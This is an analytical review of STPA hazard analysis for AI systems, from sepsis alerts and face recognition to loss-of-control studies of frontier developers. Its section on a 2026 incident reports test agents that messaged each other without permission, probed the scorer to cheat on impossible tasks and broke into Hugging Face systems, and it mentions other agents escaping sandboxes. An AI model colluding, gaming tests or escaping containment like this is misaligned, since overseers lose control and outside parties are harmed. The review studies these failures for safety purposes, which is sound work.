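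Testing the model on infants held out of training does not help, because their records contain the same clue. Comparing groups may not help either, because the alert will have the same error rates for girls and boys if doctors order cultures equally often for both. Accuracy is the most misleading measure, since it falls by only 4.5 percentage points when the alert stops working altogether. A real model would also use other features, so it would probably lose only part of its ability.

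In STPA terms, the data team is the controller and choosing the clinical variables is its control action. The action is unsafe if the team includes a variable that staff create only after they suspect sepsis, because the alert has to work before then. Rismani and colleagues link this hazard to loss of life, credibility and quality. In one of their loss scenarios, the hazard arises because the data team never asked physicians what data the model needed. A suitable requirement would have the team record who creates each feature and when, and have a doctor from the ward check the list, since she could probably spot the culture order in minutes. However, the lead author left clinicians out of the diagram for this boundary, so a reader would have to find them in the scenarios.

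The lead author probably did not discover this hazard in the Dutch project. The algorithm in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* relies on heart-rate and oxygen readings that exist whether or not a doctor is worried, so its developers had already avoided at least the obvious form of the problem. She had read their paper and spoken to them, and may have learned about the hazard from them.

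### How an audit would find the same fault

A hospital could also catch the fault by running the alert silently on new patients and recording whether each alarm came before or after the culture order. With the invented model, every alarm would come after the order. The staff could see the pattern with fewer than 100 septic infants. At the Dutch study's rate of about 24 a year, the first ten would take about five months. The developers would then have to repeat much of the work of training and tuning the model, but no infant would have come to harm. If the hospital skipped the silent trial and told doctors to rely on the alert, they might learn about the fault from late diagnoses.

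An auditor can work even faster if the old records show when staff entered each item. She can delete everything entered after the doctor's first suspicion and test the model on the rest. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the Epic Sepsis Model, a product for adult patients from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Many hospitals use the model, and it appears accurate when evaluators include predictions made after patients had tests or treatment for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

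The researchers examined about 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. When they counted only predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports 53% for predictions made before staff ordered a blood culture, a slightly different cut-off.

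Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own belief that a patient has sepsis. The drop in accuracy is consistent with her explanation but does not prove it. Patients are usually less visibly ill before anyone recognises sepsis, so even a model without such data would probably be less accurate at that stage. Epic told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published good results for patients.

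Kamran and colleagues needed time stamps to find the leak, but not a control diagram. Audits miss this kind of leak only if they ignore when each piece of data entered the record, so it was "missed" only in the weaker senses of the word. The advantage of a hazard analysis here would be its timing. The data team could have used it to check each feature before training, whereas this audit came after many hospitals had adopted the model.

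### Prescription scores and police face searches

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to a risk score that many American doctors and pharmacists see when they prescribe or dispense drugs such as opioids, and to a face recognition system for police. The researchers had no direct access to the drug score, the police version of the face recognition system or the data behind either. They worked from user manuals, legal documents, patents, government testimony and research in which others had rebuilt similar drug scores.

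Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert carried out the first analysis, and four machine learning researchers and the STPA expert carried out the second. The researchers write that the sociologist's involvement benefited both analyses, though only the first team included one. They also warn that an STPA depends more on the particular experts who take part than a conventional safety analysis does.

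Jatho and colleagues started with more than 30 possible losses for the drug score and merged them into five groups, including death, untreated pain and coerced criminality. Their main finding was a mismatch between the system's purpose and its target. States wanted to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but according to the researchers, the score targets drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. A doctor who turns away a high-scoring patient may reduce diversion, but a patient in severe pain may then buy something more dangerous on the street. The researchers point out that overdose deaths rose nationally while prescribing and diversion fell. Many other things changed in those years, so we can't conclude from these trends that the score caused any deaths.

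Doctors also face pressure from their patients' combined scores, and a doctor can protect her own rating by refusing a patient whose treatment is working. A more accurate score would not necessarily remove this pressure. This is the paper's best candidate for a hazard that an audit of the model would miss, but the researchers inferred it from documents and did not measure how often doctors refuse patients for this reason.

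The researchers could use STPA to explain why error rates mattered but not to measure them, so they also needed an output audit to judge how serious the errors were. Kilby (2021), which they cite, tested models built from similar data. Of the patients with the highest 1% of scores, only 11% were true positives, and these made up 37% of all the patients the model should have found. Among 100,000 patients, a model with these rates would correctly flag 110, wrongly flag 890 and miss about 187.

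Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that others had already identified the mismatch between diversion and overdoses. They argue that the earlier discovery took substantial research, while they reached it in the first steps of STPA. But they had read that research before they began, and it is much easier to ask the right question when you already know the answer. The same applies to their suggestion that STPA could have revealed early that the health risk score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues needed a check for racial disparities.

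The face recognition analysis includes 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, all of them decisions by developers. It uses a modified version of one of STPA's four categories, which covers whether a controller does too much or too little of something instead of whether it continues for too long or stops too soon. This suits machine learning, where many decisions are about amounts, such as how many photographs to collect or how often to update them. One control action is to define social and ethical measures of success. If developers fail to do this, investigators may place too much confidence in a match.

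In one loss scenario, the software proposes someone who merely resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and police obtain a warrant. Jatho and colleagues say that their analysis produces such scenarios mechanically, without unstructured reflection. This seems too strong, because someone on the team had to think of the witness, who is not a developer and does not appear in the unsafe actions.

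An outside reviewer might also have questioned an entry about match settings. It covers both the number of candidates the software returns and the threshold for a match, and it lists missed matches as the result of a low setting and false matches as the result of a high one. This is correct for the number of candidates but backwards for a confidence threshold, because a low threshold lets more false matches through. The entry would be correct if the threshold measured the distance between two faces, but the table does not specify this. Developers who based a safety requirement on the entry could adjust the software in the wrong direction.

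The researchers describe STPA as repeatable, but no second team repeated either analysis. These cases are also not fully independent of PHASE, since two of the paper's authors, Jatho and Kroll, worked with Rismani and Moon on the 2022 interview study of practitioners at six companies.

### Rules for an AI agent's tools

More recently, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email. Its example is an invented agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

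Following the early steps of STPA, the researchers ask what each stakeholder values and define losses from the answers. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice of changes. The first resulting requirement is that emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. The second is that the agent must promptly notify everyone else at a meeting when it changes the time. The second requirement is needed because an agent that never sent an email would satisfy the first.

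They then rewrite each requirement as a rule that software outside the language model can check. Before an email goes out, the software blocks any information private to someone other than the recipient. After every calendar change, it requires one email to each attendee. A language model might follow a written instruction most of the time, but it could not bypass a separate program that inspects every use of a tool.

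The researchers tested the rules by describing the agent in Alloy, a language for formal models, and having its analyser search every sequence of events up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but it found none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting under them. This is a stronger kind of result than a list of hazards, but it holds only for the formal model. It also depends on labels, since the software can block the appointment only if something has marked it as private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

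The paper's leak example is better evidence for turning a hazard into a requirement, a step the PHASE guideline leaves out, than for finding hazards. The paper presents the leak as its motivating problem before introducing STPA, describes no control diagram, and does not go through the four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help people carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors. From the analysis, the researchers derived 21 principles for the tool's output and eight for the system around it, and they enforce each one at a specific place in the software. The researchers who built the tool also chose the method and carried out the analysis.

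### When the analyst is also the proponent

The PHASE cases have a similar weakness because their lead author also wrote the guideline. An analyst who hopes a method will work may keep going until it produces something interesting, and readers cannot tell how much of the result came from her persistence rather than the method.

The analyst checked her hazards against published research and with experts. These checks can remove implausible hazards, but they are less useful for finding missing ones, since experts may share her blind spots. They also favour known hazards. If a hazard passes because it appears in the literature, a careful reader could have found it there without STPA.

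The interviews also make it hard to tell which hazards STPA itself uncovered. The lead author spent hours interviewing developers and artists about their work before drawing the text-to-image diagrams. If an engineer complained in an interview that filter requirements always arrived late, the hazard would have come from her. To separate the effect of STPA from that of the interviews, a second person would have to list hazards from the same transcripts without using STPA. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models, but both are hazard analysis methods, and the comparison did not include a list made without one.

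Rismani and colleagues report using feedback from a pilot of PHASE with students on a graduate course to improve the guideline. They do not report how far the students agreed with each other or with the lead author about the hazards. That comparison could have shown whether different analysts find the same hazards.

The cases show that an analyst using STPA can identify specific, plausible hazards in data preparation, teamwork and use, even without access to the model. Because no audit team worked on any of these systems in parallel, the cases don't show whether competent auditors would have missed those hazards. Rismani and colleagues also don't report that any developer changed a system because of the analyses, so there is no evidence that the analyses reduced harm.

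A direct test need not take long, if 10 to 12 hours per boundary is typical. A hospital could leave a culture-order feature in old sepsis records and give them to two teams with equal time and access to the ward's doctors. One team would audit a model trained on the records, and the other would carry out an STPA of how the hospital had prepared the records. Neither team should include anyone who helped develop its method. Someone outside both teams should record whether each team found the feature, how long it took, and which of its other findings were wrong.

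## Analyses of frontier AI developers and the incidents of 2026

In the product cases, the diagram showed the company that built the AI as one or two boxes, such as the overloaded responsible AI team that sent its filter settings late. Two groups of researchers have since widened the analysis to ask how people keep control of an AI system in operation, and one of them analysed a whole frontier developer. Both groups published before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two groups' lists of hazards can therefore be compared with a real failure, which was not possible in any of the product cases.

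### A developer that uses its own coding agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's software and may influence the systems that train and test future models. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could reach that state even if the model had no hostile intent, for example if agents wrote code much faster than reviewers could read it.

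The researchers had no inside access to any company, so they based a hypothetical developer on public documents, mainly the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks. They assumed the developer already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and restricted environments for some agents. They then used three methods to look for what could still go wrong.

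| Method | What the analyst starts from | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | A written plan of who should control what | Missing owners, duties and feedback |
| STPA | A diagram of controllers, actions and feedback | Unsafe actions and the reasons for them |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Everyday tasks and how they depend on each other | Normal variations that add up to a danger |

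### Duties without a named owner

STECA is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst reads the plan and checks that every control loop has a controller, an action and feedback. Frontier developers don't publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the frameworks, reports and laws. Where these sources did not specify who was responsible for something, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

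Their model has 21 rows, one for each control relationship, and they found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents are fairly detailed about technical controls but much thinner on who manages them. For four actions, they name nobody who carries them out:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use
- assessing the catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
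- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who is responsible for them.

The documents also leave out who writes the policies behind several automated controls. For instance, companies describe software that lets an agent run some commands and sends others to a person for approval, but they don't say who decides which commands need approval. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so if a company grants a hundred small exceptions over a year, each may look reasonable and nobody may notice how loose the policy has become.

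Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents specify who can widen a model's deployment but not who can narrow it. A senior safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but they found nobody with the power to withdraw it. Another row of their own analysis partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer the power to restrict how widely a model is deployed. A narrower, more defensible finding is that developers say they can pause or restrict a model already in use, but don't say who would give the order.

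These are gaps in what companies publish. The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have an owner for each duty without naming that person. To find out more, they compared the requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as met, violated or unknown, but they do not report how many received each mark. The figure of 50 therefore measures how much outsiders cannot check, and a company with excellent internal controls could produce the same number.

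### An order to stop that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers identified three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the AI agent. The controlled process was the company's code. The researchers examined seven control actions, such as shutting an agent down or changing its permissions, and listed 22 ways these could be unsafe.

In the researchers' main example, the safety staff shut an agent down only after it has produced something harmful. The staff may see the need to act but have to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. The researchers also describe controllers who assume a colleague is dealing with the problem, and controllers who have seen so many harmless alarms that they no longer react to a real one.

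The researchers used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to group them into 35 general patterns. They checked the scenarios but advise readers to treat the patterns as candidates, since a language model can influence which possibilities people consider.

The analysis covers six losses, all from the developer's point of view: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. Carlucci and colleagues leave harm to the rest of society to a higher-level analysis because they think mixing the two would make the results too vague to act on. This keeps the boundary clear, but a fairness specialist would find little to work with, because unfair treatment could enter only indirectly, as a breach of the company's ethical standards or a threat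 to its reputation.

### Controls that weaken through ordinary use

An analyst using FRAM can trace a hazard to a combination of normal events, without finding a broken part or a bad decision. For example, an engineer might give the agent a slightly vague instruction, the agent might make a debatable choice, and a reviewer might read the result quickly at the end of the day. Each of these is normal, but together they could let a serious flaw into the company's software.

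Carlucci and colleagues modelled the coding work as six linked functions, including setting the rules, writing code with the agent, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They describe four ways in which normal variation could erode control:

- Pressure to work faster loosens several safeguards at once. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more and more code to read.
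- The company switches to a more capable model overnight, while its alarms and review rules are still set for the old one.
- Code that the agent wrote gradually becomes part of the tests and documentation that staff use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently.

The point about pressure is the most useful of these for a manager. Companies rely on several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but this works less well if the same deadline weakens all of them.

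FRAM is designed for analysts who can watch people work, but these researchers relied only on published descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs at a real company. A developer could easily check some of them, for instance by comparing the date of each new model with the date when staff last adjusted the alarms. The researchers also report discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

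Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would have produced none of their findings. This is true but sets a low bar, because model tests are not meant to show who at the company may pause the model. It would have been more informative to compare their findings with those of an experienced security manager who read the same documents without using a formal method.

### A checklist of ways to lose control

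Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) had a more general aim in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which was to give STPA analysts a set of AI-related prompts for identifying unsafe actions and explaining their causes. They considered a simple arrangement in which people control a system that contains an AI, and sorted possible causes by where they arise in the control loop.

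Some causes lie in the controllers' rules. The limits on the AI may be missing or out of date, or a company may relax them after a lucky period without accidents. People may know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. Other causes lie in the controllers' understanding of the AI. They may underestimate its abilities, or believe it has the intended goals because it passed tests that an AI with other goals could also pass. The AI may also fail to comply with an instruction, and commands or feedback may be late, missing or wrong.

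Barrett and colleagues pay particular attention to how controls weaken over time. Citing Leveson, they explain that this often happens while nothing goes wrong, and that investigators make a mistake when they address only the event that set off an accident. They recommend regular audits of the controls and a safety check whenever someone changes the system.

To try out their prompts, they imagined an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Many of the prompts applied, which suggests that analysts can use them, but nobody compared the results with those of analysts working without the prompts. The study covers only systems in operation. It leaves out design and development, the managers and regulators above the controllers, and interactions between AI agents. Sean Fillingham worked on both this study and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, so agreement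 between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

### Three warnings before the breach

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

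OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

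By OpenAI's account, its staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message exchange, and unauthorised internet access | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
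| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |

On 8 July agents were communicating again. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI found evidence only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then stopped the tests.

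OpenAI also says that, when it made the repairs in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its importance. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June, just over a week earlier, had known about the exchange.

This is more concrete than most of the evidence about divided teams, which comes from employees' general accounts of their work. It concerns a specific finding, made in May, that failed to reach specific people. But it reveals little about the division between safety and fairness teams, because OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the problem or say whom that team told. OpenAI's remarks on classification are closer to the usual complaint about silos. It says that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and that responding may require specialists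 in alignment, safety, security and model training.

OpenAI is also the only source for the sequence of warnings. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and they did not check the company's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

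OpenAI had reasons to present itself well, so its admissions are more persuasive than its reassurances. In August it said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that review could change the account.

### Tests that could not be passed

OpenAI's test setup also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR likewise found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. The test's developers had not intended to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a given flaw is exploitable.

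OpenAI had already encountered a version of this problem in May. It had unintentionally given agents training tasks that needed files they could not access. It says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

ExploitGym's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible, a claim OpenAI examined in its investigation. OpenAI does not say whether the staff who ran the July test knew this beforehand. If they did not, the case would resemble the supply chains that Widder and Nafus described, in which people who receive a dataset know little about its faults. If they did, the question would be why nobody considered what a very persistent agent might do when it could not succeed.

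OpenAI and METR also explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because if a company only hid the answers more carefully, agents would still have an incentive to investigate the scorer.

### Incidents at other companies

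Other developers had similar problems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR said Anthropic had reported agents escaping from isolated environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR itself had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

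The problem is therefore probably not limited to OpenAI. But these short accounts do not state who configured the tests, whether outside contractors were involved, or whether anyone had raised concerns, so they cannot show that warnings were lost at Anthropic or Meta as they were at OpenAI.

### What the earlier analyses had named

Before the breach, Carlucci and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues had between them named several of the conditions behind it.

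| Condition in the OpenAI case | Carlucci and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff left the tests running after an alert | Named, as a shutdown that is missing or late | Named in general, as controllers who are too slow or unwilling to act |
| Leaders did not know what responders had found | Named in general, as missing or delayed feedback | Feedback named in general, but management left out |
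| Safeguards were too weak for the models' abilities | Named as a hazard | Named, as underestimating the AI |
| Agents in separate tests worked together | Noted as a known risk, but the STPA diagram has one agent | Left out |
| Some tasks were probably impossible | Not named | Not named |
| Another company suffered the harm | Left to a higher-level analysis | Allowed for, since any harm can count as a loss |

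The closest match concerns who has the authority to pause a system. Carlucci and colleagues had found no public record of who could order a model in use to stop. After the breach, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. It also promised to define which events staff must escalate and which teams must respond. These promises support the researchers' choice of question, but they do not prove that unclear authority caused the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff may have had the authority to stop the test but misjudged the danger.

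The restart on 7 July exposes a gap in the researchers' STPA. One of the four ways an action can be unsafe is that it stops too soon, and they left that column empty for all seven actions. This makes sense for shutting down an agent, which happens once, but would not for pausing a test. Pausing appears in their STECA model but is not one of the seven actions. An analyst who had included it would have had to ask what must be true before the test resumes. In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, while the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the agents had been working together. This is close to the mistake Barrett and colleagues warn about, of fixing the triggering event and leaving the wider problem.

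The boundary of the analysis also mattered. Carlucci and colleagues analysed agents that write code, but the breach came from test runs. They based their assumptions about monitoring partly on OpenAI's statement that it monitored almost all internal coding by agents. OpenAI has since explained that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on coding than on research work. An analyst relying on public documents could easily have assumed that a safeguard covered the test runs when it did not, a mistake that an employee who ran the tests could have quickly corrected.

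### How much a match proves

An analyst with 35 general patterns to choose from could find a match for almost any accident. "Missing or delayed feedback" would have fitted whether OpenAI's leaders learnt of the messages an hour late or never. A match is more impressive when the analyst had said something specific enough to be wrong, such as that no one held the power to pause. By that standard, the earlier analyses had one good match and several loose ones. They missed the impossible tasks, which OpenAI calls a significant factor in the agents' behaviour.

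Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because people who know what happened in July can pick out the one alert that mattered, which the on-call staff could not do in June. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months of monitoring its coding agents, or six to seven a day. The alert of 27 June came from a different tool, and OpenAI does not say how many alerts that tool produced. But if the staff were used to a similar stream, most of the alerts they saw would have turned out to be unimportant.

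A fairer test is whether a sensible rule, written beforehand, would have made them stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders had confirmed that agents were using the message exchange, so the alert was not false. The new rule would probably have stopped the test if staff had classed the alert as serious enough. The rule would also interrupt some harmless work, but OpenAI does not estimate how often.

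### A hazard created by an output audit

ExploitGym is an output audit, because it scores a model by whether the model's attack succeeds. OpenAI was using it to find out how dangerous its models were, but the way OpenAI ran the audit created another danger, which a manager who saw only the scores would not have learnt about.

Other checks on outputs could have revealed the problem. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's software and instructions. An audit of the product could therefore have been reassuring even though the same model was far more dangerous in the laboratory. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging its own remedies,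 and it already knew what to look for. Still, its results suggest that the hazard was visible in the agents' actions, so auditors missed it only in the weaker senses of "missed".

With a hazard analysis of the test, OpenAI could have known earlier what to look for. The analyst would have asked what an agent might do with a task it could not complete, who would notice, and who could stop the run. She might not have thought of agents cooperating, because Barrett and colleagues had deliberately left that possibility out and Carlucci and colleagues had drawn only one agent.

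Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly give a designated auditor confidential figures on how their controls perform, including the time between an alert and an intervention. In this case, the affected service was shut down eight days after the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI stopped the tests for good 23 days after the alert.

METR has asked companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, investigators would focus on what drove the agents and how training and deployment produced it. METR's work at OpenAI had much the same focus. To learn why the warnings were not passed on, an investigator would also need the alert records and staff messages from May to July, and interviews with the people who were on call on 27 June.

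## Comparisons between hazard analysis methods

Studies of whether STPA reveals more than other methods have mostly compared it with FMEA, in which an analyst lists how each component or step can fail. These studies also give some idea of how long an analysis takes and how much the result depends on the analyst.

### How FMEA ranks failures

An analyst using FMEA breaks a system into components, or a process into steps, and writes down what each one is for. She then lists its failure modes, which are the ways it could go wrong. For each failure mode she records the effect, the cause and any control that might catch it, such as a test or an inspection. She scores all three, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number (RPN):

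RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team then works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect, so the score is easy to misread. The car industry's scales work this way, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used them to analyse text-to-image models at Google. They examined the step that filters sensitive records out of the training data. The filter could fail completely, perhaps because nobody had required one, and the model might then reproduce the records in its output. The control is to check the data before training. With invented scores of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, the RPN would be 96 out of a possible 1,000. If nobody checked the data before training, the detection score might rise to 9 and the RPN to 216.

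Even experienced analysts can get the FMEA detection scale backwards. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They scored severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, and defined a detection score of 5 to mean that existing checks will very probably catch the failure. In practice, they gave higher scores to failures that were less likely to be caught. They thought that reviews and tests had a 20–39% chance of catching a fault in the switch from automatic to manual braking, and scored it 4 for detection. With 5 for severity and 4 for occurrence, its risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three scores, was 80, the joint highest in their table. Under their written definition, the detection score would have been 2 and the RPN 40.

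Multiplying the scores can also hide a serious failure. Sulaman and colleagues gave the top severity score to an attacker impersonating one of the car's measuring devices, but they considered this so unlikely that its RPN was 15, the lowest of the 21. They warn that the RPN can be misleading. STPA has no corresponding step, so its users avoid this mistake but may have a long list and little guidance on where to start.

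### What each analysis left out

The text-to-image case in the PHASE paper comes from the Google study. At each of the study's three stages, the lead author did both an FMEA and an STPA, each of which took her 10 to 12 hours. Three co-authors commented on her drafts.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining models in a demo | 14 | 16 |
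| The filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and are weak evidence about the methods. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and the researchers describe most of the lists as incomplete.

The lead author identified filters that remove too much or too little using both STPA and FMEA. She also used both methods to identify a hazard that the researchers believe is new, the effect of English-word filters on lexical change. A filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the model could fail to respond correctly to prompts from artists in those groups. Because both methods led to this hazard, the study's most original finding is not evidence for choosing STPA over FMEA.

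Only her STPA revealed the problem of late filtering requirements from the responsible AI team. This is the study's best evidence that STPA reveals problems between teams, but her choice of steps for the FMEA explains part of the difference. She took six steps from Google's published description of the data for its Parti model, and all six remove something from the dataset. Sending the requirements was not one of the steps, so the FMEA gave her no reason to ask how it could go wrong. If she had included it, FMEA would also have led her to consider a delay.

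The same thing happened at the third stage. She listed seven steps in the filmmaker's work but analysed only three, from entering a prompt to choosing an image, which left out showing the storyboard to the client and responding to feedback. Her STPA included the client, and one entry covers the client sending the requirements late. STPA still has an advantage here, because an analyst who has to draw the controllers is more likely to include the people than one who starts from a list of filters.

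Rismani and colleagues do not count how many problems appeared in both analyses, or list any that only FMEA revealed. One person did both analyses, so the first could also have informed the second. The study provides no evidence for the researchers' claim that using the same methods at all three stages "created dialogue between siloed teams", because they carried out the analyses themselves and the developers only answered interview questions.

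Sulaman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving each method to a different person. One had already done an STPA of the collision-avoidance system for an earlier paper. Another, with 20 years of industry experience, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. By the researchers' own rough estimate, both analyses took about the same time. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. They counted 13 as shared, leaving nine found only with STPA and eight only with FMEA, and concluded that the methods give similar results.

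This contradicts the claim in Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook that, in every comparison, STPA had found everything the older methods found. The eight hazards missing from the STPA include the attacker and the failed switch to manual braking, which had the joint highest RPN. These omissions may be due to the analyst rather than the method, since he had about five years of research experience and his colleague had 20 years in industry.

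STPA produced more specific causes than FMEA. In the STPA, the analyst attributed many of the hazards to delayed or missing messages, while the causes in the FMEA were often as brief as "software defect". Two of the hazards found only with STPA involved interactions between components, compared with none of those found only with FMEA. The two methods performed almost equally on software faults, where STPA's supporters expect FMEA to fail.

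Neither analyst identified a hazard involving human error, though both were experienced and used recognised methods. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but its purpose is to warn a driver, who might ignore the warning or come to rely on the brakes, much like the doctor who relaxes because the sepsis alert is silent. In the STPA, the analyst rated a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would take over if everything else worked. Choosing STPA does not guarantee that anyone will consider how people respond to a machine.

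According to Sulaman and colleagues, people who had helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one comparison, Fleming and colleagues (2012) studied a procedure for airliners to change altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements that neither official analysis document contained. This is better evidence than a comparison of two lists by the same person, because the official analysts had good reason to be thorough. But the official analysis appeared in 2008, so Fleming's team could build on it.

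### Requirements found and time spent

A comparison with only one analyst for each method can't separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, addressed this by having groups swap methods. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, or equipment that warns pilots of a mid-air collision. The students had two hours of training for each method and up to two hours for each analysis, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

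| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The groups using STPA listed about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA and took about 23% longer, so the extra time accounts for much of the advantage, but not all. They used almost the whole two hours and might have listed more with a later deadline. The students found STPA's diagrams and tables harder to understand than those of the other methods. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in how applicable the students found the methods, but in one of the paper's tests, they rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003).

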